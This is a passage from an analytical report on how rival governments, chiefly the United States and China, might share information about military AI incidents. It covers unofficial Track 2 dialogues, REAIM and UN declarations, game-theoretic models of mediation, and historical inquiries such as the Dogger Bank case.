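Governments need shared terms before they can usefully warn each other about AI incidents, and officials are often in a poor position to develop them. If a delegate from state A tells an official meeting that nobody in the country knows how its warning software would react to a storm, its rival B will take this as an admission by A's government. A retired general from A can say the same thing over dinner, and A's government can deny that he speaks for it.

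Unofficial dialogues let rivals communicate indirectly. Track 2 dialogues are between people who hold no government office, and Track 1.5 dialogues also include officials who attend informally. Multilateral meetings are another indirect route. Officials there speak for their governments but address everyone at once, and a rival can learn from what they sign or refuse to sign.

### From a meeting to a decision-maker

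R. David Edelman, a former US official now at MIT, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of each question, so they rely on outsiders to explore where two countries' policies might overlap. Governments can then take up an idea or drop it, and can deny any involvement.

Suppose the retired general tells an expert from B that A's officers see only a threat score, without the radar data behind it. This will change B's reconnaissance flights only if the general is right about the current software and is willing to talk, if B's expert reports the remark, and if an official believes it and passes it to whoever plans the flights. If each of those five steps worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, the information would get through in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of cases. (The numbers are invented.)

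Unofficial dialogues have become harder to arrange. Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that experts need to be able to talk without fearing trouble with later travel or exchanges. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants could disclose capabilities their governments want to keep secret, which gives governments a reason to restrict who attends. The obstacles to getting what participants learn to decision-makers differ by country. In China, junior officials tend to delay bad news or keep it from their superiors, and in Washington an official briefed on the talks may lose the job after an election.

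### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The teams met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. Two private foundations funded the dialogue.

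Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense for policy, has led the American team in recent years. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists a Chinese team that includes two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University, and specialists in military law and international relations. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", so outsiders cannot judge how close the whole team is to the Chinese military.

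The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explains the reason for the memos in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event. If either the Americans or the Chinese think the other side does not understand these failures and will rush weapons into service, they have a reason to cut corners too. From the memos, each team learned that the other knew the dangers. Meserole believes this helped to answer people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready. However, the memos reflected only what the experts knew, and the officers buying the weapons might have known less.

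### Two glossaries

The teams soon found that they used the same words differently. Tsinghua proposed 64 terms for a glossary and Brookings 42, and they worked on 25 together. Each team wrote its own definitions rather than trying to write shared ones, drawing on its country's official documents where it could, and in August 2024 they published parallel lists. At a round in Munich in February 2025 they exchanged 20 more terms about AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

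The table compares three entries from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) with their Chinese counterparts. The first two Chinese entries come from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and the third from Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). The last column is a judgement.

| Term | American team | Chinese team | Where they could misunderstand each other |
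|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets without further human action once switched on | Either "acceptable" or "unacceptable"; the unacceptable kind is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by itself | A drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order is autonomous to the Americans and not "unacceptable" to the Chinese |
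| Meaningful human control | Operators decide knowingly, have enough information and training, and use a tested weapon | A person confirms at critical points, such as before a strike; not an official military term | An officer who approves a strike in a few seconds might meet the Chinese wording but not the American |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | No established definition; anything that falls short of control | A Chinese report of "loss of control" might describe a much smaller fault than an American reader expects |

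Neither list is official policy. But an American diplomat who hears a Chinese colleague support a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons can now see that the ban might cover almost no real weapons, since any with an off switch would be exempt. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who worked on the terms, thinks the most useful part was learning why the two sides defined them differently.

### Scenarios and mixed teams

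Jacquelyn Schneider, whose Hoover Institution games are described earlier, wrote scenarios for the American team. They covered disinformation, the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons, and AI's connection to nuclear use. She did not specify whether the failed system was American or Chinese, so that nobody had to defend their own country. In some later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to keep an AI system's mistake from escalating.

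The two sides sometimes took turns proposing scenarios. Schneider found their choices informative because they showed which dangers each side considered worst, though she did not publicly describe the differences. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who took part, said the exercises helped him see that AI could quickly give commanders better information and still make escalation more likely.

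Mixed teams are good for finding shared fears but less useful for learning how a Chinese team would interpret an American alert, because the players can ask each other. The dialogue also seems to have revealed little about either country's actual systems. When a journalist asked at the 2025 event how the two militaries' uses of AI compared, Schneider said that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

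Members of both teams have also published together. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl proposes that the two governments give notice of exercises with drone swarms and promise never to use AI to fake each other's official messages. He also wants them to expand the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to include a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

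### Did official statements follow?

In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams agreed humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle seven months later. Kahl says the group is proud that the presidents endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, attributed the presidents' agreement to the glossary.

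The timing is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the statement, but the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing each favoured this restraint for their own reasons and negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, the dialogue may still have helped by showing American officials that Beijing might be willing to state the principle publicly. Testimony from the people who drafted the statement would be much better evidence of the dialogue's influence than the order of events.

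The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 suggest that even years of unofficial dialogue can fail to prepare governments to meet. The Track 2 teams had met nine times by then, and Brookings had published suggested topics a month earlier. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, still calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The delegations either had not received the experts' knowledge of the other side or had not used it.

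Qi Haotian of Peking University, in his essay for Xiao and colleagues, writes that Track 2 talks on military AI have had "tangible policy impact". He gives no example, then asks for ways through the bureaucratic barriers. He also proposes that an AI channel should be used only to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, with blame left until later. The two governments agreed on an incident channel three months later, but others had proposed one too, so his influence is also hard to isolate.

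### The simulations behind the Quincy manual

An older series of exercises examined how Americans and Chinese behave in a crisis. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, drew on more than 15 years of these simulations and dialogues for *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials that is current to August 2026. Quincy's Michael Swaine and Harvard's Iain Johnston led the American side, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency and Pacific Command paid for the project. The Chinese partner was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which has links to the Chinese military, and the Chinese participants were scholars, former officials and retired officers. Both militaries therefore probably had a way to hear the results.

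The simulations, together with past crises, showed several ways in which each side misreads the other.

| Act | How the other side tends to read it | What may lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| China does not answer early messages | Americans see hostility or obstruction | Its leaders have not yet agreed on what caused the crisis and what outcome they want |
| Washington proposes an early call between presidents | China's president may take a rigid, accusing position | Americans expect the leaders to settle the matter quickly |
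| US forces go on alert as a precaution | Chinese leaders see escalation and respond in kind | A defensive measure |
| China sends coast guard ships instead of the navy | Americans look at what the ships do and ignore their type | China considers this the milder choice |
| China places cyber tools in American networks | Americans may see preparation for an attack | Chinese players may think of it as gathering intelligence |

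The manual has only one paragraph on AI, so the games do not show how players would react to a rival's opaque software. Two findings still bear on A and B. If Chinese leaders already see a defensive alert as deliberate escalation, they are likely to see an alert ordered by software the same way. Chinese players also began by asking who was to blame and whether the event could have been an accident, so a notice about an AI malfunction would be most useful if it arrived during that discussion.

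The strength of the evidence is hard to judge. The manual combines the simulations with historical cases and other research, and it is often unclear which of them supports a given finding. The manual also does not give the number of simulations. Retired officers may be calmer than leaders who fear losing a war.

The project shows more clearly than the nuclear statement how an idea reaches officials. The manual contains 13 guidelines for crises, such as sending clear signals and not treating silence as hostile. Quincy Institute sources said in private communications that Track 2 participants had agreed to the guidelines, and that the Pentagon and China's defence ministry had discussed many of them in an official working group without reaching a final agreement. The two sides still disagreed over whether to manage crises or first change the American policies that Beijing blames for them.

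### Official lines and overstated access

Chinese participants in these dialogues may simply repeat what their government says in public. At the Brookings event, Lu said that China was holding back from an AI arms race, which is close to Beijing's official position. Such a statement gives the Americans little information if the participant would make it whether or not it was true.

Departures from the official line are more informative. Qi repeats Beijing's statement that it does not seek an AI arms race, but also writes that neither country is willing to look weak in military AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, replying to Sisson, complains that in many systems supposedly under human control, the person gives only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". He does not say whose systems. American officials who read this learn that an informed Chinese expert distrusts claims of human control, and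 they could ask in official talks how the Chinese military avoids the problem.

Closeness to the government also has an advantage, because speakers who stay near the official line may be more likely to have their reports reach a minister than franker scholars, who may have nobody in government to brief. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Chinese experts' views are not official policy but do help shape the debate in Beijing.

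Participants on both sides may exaggerate their access, and organisers who need donors have a reason to claim influence. Edelman himself doubts that a Track 2 dialogue can ever claim more access than officials have. B could test a participant from A by asking for a small fact that it can check later, such as which office in A would receive a warning about a malfunction. A correct answer would show that the participant can reach someone who knows, but it would not prove that the minister listens to the participant.

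Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommend bringing more scientists and technical experts into such dialogues. These experts would ask better questions about how software fails, but those who have worked on weapons also know the most secrets, so governments may be least willing to let them travel.

### REAIM and the political declaration

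The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. Each produced a non-binding text that governments could endorse. The United States led a separate Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls for lawful use, human accountability and safeguards against unintended escalation.

| Text | Supporters | United States | China |
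|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political declaration, November 2023 | 55 by April 2025 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The totals for the first two summits are from RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, and the total for the declaration is from Camp and Bachman. The figure for A Coruña comes from the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Only 35 of the 85 countries present had signed by the end of the summit, and others joined later. Pakistan is on the list but India is not, although they used AI-augmented weapons against each other in 2025. RSIS considers it unclear whether there will be another summit.

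Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that the 2026 declaration calls for governments to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". That exception lets each government share nothing, but a record of which ones published something would still have been useful. Neither the United States nor China has made even this limited commitment.

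Their refusals are hard to interpret, because a government may stay out for reasons unrelated to its weapons. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign. China's choices over three summits are a little more informative, because it accepted the general text of 2023 and then declined the next two. Other governments could reasonably ask Chinese diplomats what had changed.

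### The United Nations

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI and international security by 167 votes to 5. A second resolution, calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to United Nations records. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine nuclear-armed states, voted against the second resolution. The United States and Russia had opposed both resolutions in committee the month before, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

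Washington, London and Paris voted against the resolution even though all three had promised in 2022 not to let AI launch nuclear weapons. They may have objected because it covered whole command networks as well as the final decision, or because it also mentioned the total elimination of nuclear weapons. A recorded vote doesn't include a government's reasons, so someone who saw only the vote could wrongly conclude that the three wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

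The first resolution led to an informal exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes it as the first UN gathering of governments and civil society on military AI as a whole. The UN handles autonomous weapons separately, and 163 states supported that year's resolution on them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other arms producers had weakened the text, and that governments left open whether any future rules would be binding.

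### What a submission reveals

Governments also send the UN written positions, which can be more informative than votes because they include reasons. China's definition of "unacceptable" weapons, given in the glossary, comes from a paper it submitted in 2022. A weapon must have all five features in this definition to count as unacceptable. China also argued that autonomy at a single stage of an attack does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that broad bans could weaken countries' legitimate defence.

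A government that wants to keep a weapon will try to define a ban to exclude it. The paper therefore suggests that China wanted to keep the option of using autonomy for some stages of an attack, as long as a person could intervene. It does not show whether China had such weapons, how well they worked or how often anyone would intervene. The same caution applies to the American directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate.

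The passage most relevant to A and B is Beijing's statement that highly autonomous drones raise no humanitarian concern if they only gather intelligence. That position is defensible in talks about the laws of war, but inadvertent escalation is likely to start with intelligence and warning software. B could read A's submission and still not know whether A's software is allowed to raise an alert by itself, because the negotiators in Geneva were discussing who may fire.

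## Mediation by a third party

A government might tell a third country in confidence whether its software can raise an alert by itself, even if it says nothing about this at the UN and would never tell its rival. The third country could pass on all or part of the answer, or use it to suggest a way out of a crisis. Governments often accept such help. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reports that third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those from 1990 onwards. It is harder to say how often the help made a difference, which depends partly on what the two sides are unsure about.

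### Four kinds of help

People use the word "mediation" for quite different activities.

| Form | What the third party does | What it could do for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Good offices | Provides a place or channel and stays out of the talks | Lend a villa where officers from A and B can meet unseen |
| Message-carrying | Takes messages from one side to the other, often in separate meetings | Tell A that B's flights will end on Friday |
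| Mediation with proposals | Suggests terms, and may add rewards or threats | Propose that B's aircraft keep 100 km from the coast while A takes its missile crews off alert |
| Independent fact-finding | Gathers its own evidence and reports on it | Examine A's records to learn whether software ordered the alert |

Almost any government can host talks or carry messages, but few can reward or punish two hostile states. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, note that mediators mostly carry information. This can be valuable when rivals cannot meet. The United States and Iran, for example, have no embassies in each other's capitals. In 1993 Israel's government faced strong opposition at home to direct talks with the Palestinians, and Norway helped it hold them in secret.

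In such cases the third party carries messages between rivals that have no direct line. Players in the CSIS crisis games also wanted third parties mainly for this purpose. Rivals that already have a working line need some other reason to use a mediator.

### When a go-between adds nothing

Suppose A and B are dividing $100, as in Fearon's example. A has a 40% chance of winning a war, which would cost A $10. War would cost B either $10 or $50, with equal probability, and A does not know which. Fighting is then worth $40 − $10 = $30 to A. It is worth $60 − $10 = $50 to B if B's cost is $10, and $60 − $50 = $10 if B's cost is $50.

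A can ask for $50, which B will accept in either case, or for $90, which B will accept only if war would hurt it badly. Asking for $90 brings A $90 if B accepts and an average of $30 if they fight, so it is worth ½ × 90 + ½ × 30 = $60 on average. A therefore asks for $90 and runs a 50% risk of war. Talking does not reduce the risk, because even if war would hurt B badly, B would deny it to get $50 instead of $10. The example is Fey and Ramsay's, except that they leave A's chance of winning open.

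If a mediator passes on what B tells it, B has the same reason to lie as it would in direct talks. If the mediator keeps B's answer to itself, B can be honest, but A learns nothing. Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a wide range of crises, mediation cannot produce any outcome that direct talks could not, whichever side the mediator favours. Their theorem applies if neither side can be forced into a settlement worse than war, if the uncertainty is about resolve or the costs of fighting, and if the mediator knows only what the two sides tell it.

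A mediator with its own sources could do more by sharing what it knows with the rivals. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, Robert Gates, then the US deputy national security adviser, visited both countries. He shared American intelligence and the results of war games, which indicated that neither country would gain from a war.

Statistics on past disputes give this argument some support. Fey and Ramsay cite Burcu Savun's estimate that a mediator with no information of its own has a 1.4% chance of success, compared with almost 40% for a well-informed one. Savun used mediators' embassies, trade and alliances to measure how well informed they were. These ties also give mediators influence, so information may explain only part of the gap. *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) argues that mediators do better when they are experienced diplomats who know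 the combatants well, because combatants have reasons to mislead them.

Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed 688 disputes. Arbitrators and third parties who got negotiations started had a statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended, but go-betweens did not. However, the estimate for go-betweens is so imprecise that their true effect could be larger than that of the others. Helping the two sides communicate, for example by providing a meeting place, was associated with almost three times the odds of a dispute ending, but governments may accept such help mainly when they are ready to settle anyway.

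### Whose advice a government believes

A mediator with good information still has to convince the parties. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, by contrast, Russia warned Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

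Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the difference to the mediators' loyalties. Haig sympathised with Britain, so Argentina expected him to say that Britain would fight whether or not it was true. Russia sympathised with Serbia and did not want it to give way needlessly.

In Kydd's model, a neutral mediator that wants only peace has the same problem as Haig. Suppose a mediator is advising A on whether to make a concession to B, and the mediator would lose 10 if there were a war. It knows from its own sources whether the chance of B fighting is 10% or 60% if A concedes nothing. A concession would remove the danger. A neutral mediator loses nothing when A concedes, so in both cases it will say that B is ready to fight, and A will learn nothing from its advice.

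Now suppose that the mediator leans towards A and counts A's concession as a loss of 2. If the risk is 10%, the expected cost of war is 1, and it prefers to tell A to stand firm. If the risk is 60%, the expected cost is 6, and it recommends the concession. A can believe this advice because the mediator would have said something else if the danger were small. A mediator that counted the concession as a loss of 20 would never recommend one, so its advice would be worthless too. (The numbers are invented, and Kydd's model allows concessions of many sizes.)

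The Kosovo case is open to dispute. Kydd himself cites Andrew Stigler, who argues that Russia no longer sided with Milošević and that the invasion threat was unimportant. But Kydd's reasoning helps explain why good mediators are rare. Haig could predict what Britain would do because he had worked with British officials for years, but that experience had also made him partial to Britain.

The same would probably be true of military AI. Britain is likely to know more than Switzerland about American military software, but Beijing would have reason to doubt a British warning that the software might mistake Chinese flights for an attack. Beijing might believe the same warning from Russia, which is likely to know much less about the software.

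A biased mediator may do harm if the aim is to reassure a rival. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that in a single encounter, a mediator cannot build trust if it favours one side or cares only about cooperation. It needs a moderate position on the issue and must not stand to lose too much from conflict. A close ally of A might therefore be the wrong party to assure B that A's software never acts alone.

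### What a mediator can gain by holding back

Hörner and colleagues study two states that are unsure of each other's strength. In their model, a mediator with no information or power of its own can make war less likely by concealing part of what it hears.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, use a simple numerical example. Two sides divide 100 points, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A war destroys 30 points. If a strong side fights a weak one, it takes the remaining 70, while evenly matched sides get 35 each. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent expects ½ × 70 + ½ × 35 = 52.5 from fighting, so it would reject an equal split of 50 each.

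Each side tells the mediator in private whether it is strong. The mediator then follows a rule that both sides know.

| What the two sides say | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both are weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One is strong and one is weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong side five times in eight, and otherwise 50–50 |
| Both are strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and otherwise walks out, after which they fight |

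A strong side that is offered 50 cannot tell which kind of opponent it faces. Under this rule, the opponent is weak with a probability of 3/7, so fighting would bring an average of 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50. This is the same as the offer, so the strong side has no reason to refuse. A weak side has no reason to lie, because it gets 43.75 on average whether it lies or not. A false claim of strength may win it 70, but may also lead to a war that it loses.

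War therefore breaks out only if both sides are strong and the mediator walks out, so the chance of peace is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 87.5%. A mediator whose offers always revealed the opponent's strength could achieve only 80%.

Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers two states that are unsure how much the other fears casualties, not how strong the other is. B's strength affects how well A would do in a war, so doubt about it can make A settle. B's fear of casualties does not change how well A would do, and it matters to A only because it affects how much B will give up.

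The scheme requires a mediator that will sometimes withdraw even though it could have prevented a war. If it always offered a 50–50 split when both sides claimed to be strong, weak states would have more reason to claim strength too. Hörner and colleagues accept that without this commitment, a mediator may do no better than direct talks. Kydd doubts that states would believe a real mediator's threat to withdraw, since the mediator wants to prevent conflict. Casella and colleagues think professional mediators with long-term reputations could make such a commitment.

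They also tested the scheme at Columbia University, where 72 people, mostly students, played the game with the numbers above. Weak players admitted their weakness 31% of the time when they talked directly to their opponents and 57% of the time when they reported to a computer that followed the rule. But this extra honesty did not bring more peace. Players reached agreement in 57% of the direct games, 55% of those with the computer and 50% of those in which another participant acted as mediator.

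One reason is that honest strong players rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered. An equal split is barely worth accepting when everyone tells the truth. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, a strong player offered 50 can expect about 50.3 from fighting, so fighting becomes the better choice. Governments would have longer to study an offer than these players did, but they would also expect some lying, which is enough to disrupt the scheme.

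### Strength, resolve and software

A military AI system's capabilities are mainly a question of strength. If A's software can find B's mobile launchers, B can expect to do worse in a war. An outsider could test such an ability, and a mediator might also gain something by concealing part of the result. But no outsider can test A's resolve, such as how many casualties its leaders would accept. A mediator would have to ask them, and Fey and Ramsay's result suggests that B could just as well ask them itself.

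An approval rule may limit what A delegates to its AI, and an inspector could look for that rule in written orders and software. But A's leaders could change the rule within hours, and whether they would do so in a war depends on their resolve.

All these models assume that each side knows its own strength or resolve. But A may not know how its software would react if B tripled its flights, so it could not tell a mediator even if it were completely honest. The mediator could privately ask A's engineers to run the test, which A would be unlikely to do at B's request. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who meets each side privately and helps it gradually work out what a settlement would be worth to it. In the model, going back and forth between the sides always allows an efficient settlement, whereas a single round of meetings does not. Gottardi and Mezzetti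 had economic disputes in mind, so the comparison with military software is loose.

A misread reconnaissance flight also differs from a quarrel over $100 because neither side wants to fight over it. Fey and Ramsay limit their theorem to direct conflicts of interest and note that mediators can improve on direct talks in some situations where the two sides need to coordinate. If A and B both want to end their alerts but each is afraid to go first, a mediator with no secret information can suggest that they both do it at six o'clock. A and B could also arrange this by telephone, provided both were answering calls.

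Mediation may also influence what states build. A side that seems strong gets better terms, which gives it a reason to acquire AI weapons or exaggerate them. Casella and colleagues cite work by Adam Meirowitz and co-authors in which a mediator that conceals a side's weakness avoids creating this incentive, while other ways of settling disputes do not. Casella and colleagues advise caution because this kind of mediation broke down so easily in their own experiment.

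### The Dogger Bank inquiry

In October 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Russia's Baltic fleet was sailing for East Asia under Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky. The fleet had left a day early because he had heard rumours that Japanese torpedo boats were nearby, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*. On 21 October the *Kamchatka*, a transport ship that had fallen behind, fired on a Swedish vessel and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides.

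That night the admiral's ships came upon trawlers from Hull, England, fishing on the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. One trawler sent up a green flare, an ordinary fishing signal. Because of the false alarm, the Russian crews were expecting an attack and took the flare as confirmation. They opened fire, killed two fishermen, sank a trawler and hit some of their own ships. A's software could make a similar mistake if a faulty sensor had already reported an attack.

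Many people in Britain wanted war, but within a week the British and Russian governments agreed to an international inquiry, and Russia left several officers behind to give evidence. Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, heard witnesses in Paris and reported on 26 February 1905.

According to The Spectator (1905), the admirals agreed unanimously that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. They named the *Kamchatka*'s falling behind as the probable cause of the incident, and found that Rozhestvensky had personally done all he could to protect the boats he recognised as trawlers. A press cable, *The Dogger Bank Outrage*, reported that they still held him responsible for the order to fire. The Russian commissioner dissented, maintaining that suspicious vessels had been there. *The Dogger Bank Verdict* (1905), an article in New Zealand's *Cromwell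 Argus*, called his grounds "ridiculous" but considered the report a fair attempt to "split the difference". Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation.

The commission succeeded partly because it could question the fishermen and the Russian officers and compare their accounts, rather than rely on what the two governments said. Its members included an admiral from each side, which made it harder for either government to dismiss the result. The wording of its findings also helped, since Russia could more easily accept that its admiral had made a mistake than that he had knowingly fired on fishermen.

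The report came four months after the shooting, after the danger of war had passed. The agreement to hold an inquiry probably did more for peace than the findings, because it gave both governments a reason to wait. If A's drone sank one of B's patrol boats, B's leaders could likewise promise their public an investigation instead of choosing at once between retaliating and doing nothing.

Governments have rarely used such commissions. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists five reports between 1905 and 1962. In one of them, from 1922, the commission concluded that a torpedo from a German submarine had sunk the Dutch steamer *Tubantia* in 1916, but it could not determine whether the commander had attacked the ship knowingly or by mistake. An inquiry into a military AI system might end the same way, with clear evidence that the software chose the target but none about whether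 an officer had wanted it to.

An inquiry also needs the right evidence. After Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the UN's civil aviation agency had to investigate without the flight recorders, which Moscow had secretly recovered. The agency gave a much fuller account in 1993, after Russia handed over the recorders.

### The Swiss channel to Iran

Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. On 3 January 2020, an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Within hours, the Swiss embassy in Tehran reportedly delivered an American message urging Iran not to escalate. Iran's reply was angry, but the two governments kept exchanging messages. Five days after the strike, Iran warned Iraq and then fired missiles at Iraqi bases that housed American troops. It then reportedly told Washington through Switzerland that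 its retaliation was over, and the United States did not strike back.

The Swiss seem to have known nothing about Iran's plans beyond what Iran told them. By Fey and Ramsay's reasoning, they could have achieved no more than a direct line, but the two governments had no direct line. The messages also matched what each side could see. The missiles injured more than a hundred Americans but killed none, which made it easier to believe that Iran wanted to stop. Iran may have held back mainly because it feared American power, in which case the Swiss channel helped it to say that it was holding back without a public retreat.

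The channel could not prevent a mistake lower in the chain of command. On the night of the missile strike, an Iranian air defence crew expecting an American attack mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile as it left Tehran and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days. Its own investigators later blamed a misaligned radar and errors by the crew, but several governments whose citizens had died complained that the report left too much unexplained. Russia had gained more credibility in 1905 by letting foreign admirals question its officers.

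Oman took a more active part in 2025, when its foreign minister carried messages between American and Iranian negotiators in separate rooms. Israel attacked Iran in June, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States soon joined the bombing. Oman could pass on only what the two delegations told it, and it had no control over Israel, which was not at the talks. The talks also did not prevent the war that the United States was fighting with Iran in spring 2026.

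### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan. The two countries then attacked each other with missiles and drones. On 10 May, President Trump announced a ceasefire and said it had followed a long night of American mediation. Pakistan's prime minister thanked him.

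India gave a different account. Its foreign secretary said that Pakistan's director-general of military operations had called his Indian counterpart that afternoon, and that the two officers had agreed to stop firing at five o'clock. The Indian government has insisted ever since that nobody mediated.

Each government had reasons to prefer its own version. Since the Simla Agreement of 1972, India has insisted on settling its disputes with Pakistan bilaterally, and does not want outsiders involved in Kashmir. Pakistan does want them involved, and Trump wanted credit for ending a war.

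The two accounts are compatible. India acknowledges that American officials telephoned its leaders during the fighting, so the disagreement is mainly about whether those calls made a difference. American pressure may have persuaded Pakistan to make the call or India to accept the offer, and the two officers may then have settled the details themselves. Outsiders cannot tell whether they would have agreed that afternoon without the Americans.

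A mediator may therefore have to let one side deny that the mediator did anything. Such denials also complicate statistics on mediation, because researchers have to decide whether a crisis like this one counts as mediated. Whichever account is right, the military line was valuable because it let two officers who could stop the firing agree on when to stop, which would have taken longer through Washington.

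Both countries probably used AI-augmented weapons in this conflict, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that American officials examined either side's software. The third parties at the Dogger Bank inquiry and in the talks with Iran also did not have to judge what a military AI system could do or why it had acted.

### What a mediator would need

Suppose A's software has put its missile crews on alert, and A and B ask a commission to find out why. A would have to preserve the exact version of the software, its settings and the sensor data it had received before the next update replaced them. The commission's engineers could rerun that version on the same data to see whether it raised the alert again. If it did, they could remove B's flights from the data, or move them farther from the coast, to learn what had triggered the alert. They would also have to interview the officers on duty,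 because the records might not include a spoken order.

If the software repeated the mistake, the commission would know that the mistake was possible. It would still need to confirm that A had handed over the version running at the time. A could help show this if it had regularly sent B digital fingerprints of its warning software and records, as it might do with its drone logs.

The commission could keep most of what it learned private and report only whether a person or the software had raised the alert, whether an officer could have cancelled it, and whether A had fixed the fault. A discreet third party is therefore one of the few ways to ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between useful inspections and safe ones. But B's intelligence service would have a strong reason to spy on the commission, so the commission's engineers would have to work inside A's buildings and take away only their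 report.

These are some candidates for a dispute between the United States and China. The assessments are judgements.

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland or Singapore | Both governments could accept it as a host | It probably knows little about either side's military AI |
| Britain | It has technical experts and close ties to the US military | Beijing would doubt its reassurances about American systems |
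| Russia or Pakistan | Beijing might believe an unwelcome warning from it | Washington would not let it near American software |
| The United Nations | Almost every state is a member | It has no inspectors for military software, and both rivals have a veto in the Security Council |
| A commission with experts from both sides and a neutral chair | Each government has someone it trusts in the room | The experts may defend their own governments |

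Private companies have the most experience with advanced models, but the leading ones are American or Chinese. Of these options, a mixed commission seems the most promising for establishing what happened in an incident. The Dogger Bank inquiry is a precedent. The two governments could choose the members and agree on the rules before any incident, which might save weeks.

A commission would be too slow for the first hours of a crisis. A host or go-between could help then if normal lines of communication were down, and so could a third party with its own intelligence. Fey and Ramsay say a mediator might bring satellite images or intercepted communications, but that the information has to be something the two rivals cannot get themselves. In 1990 the United States could show India and Pakistan things they did not know, but it is hard to think of a country that could do this for the United States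 and China.

### Why great powers might refuse

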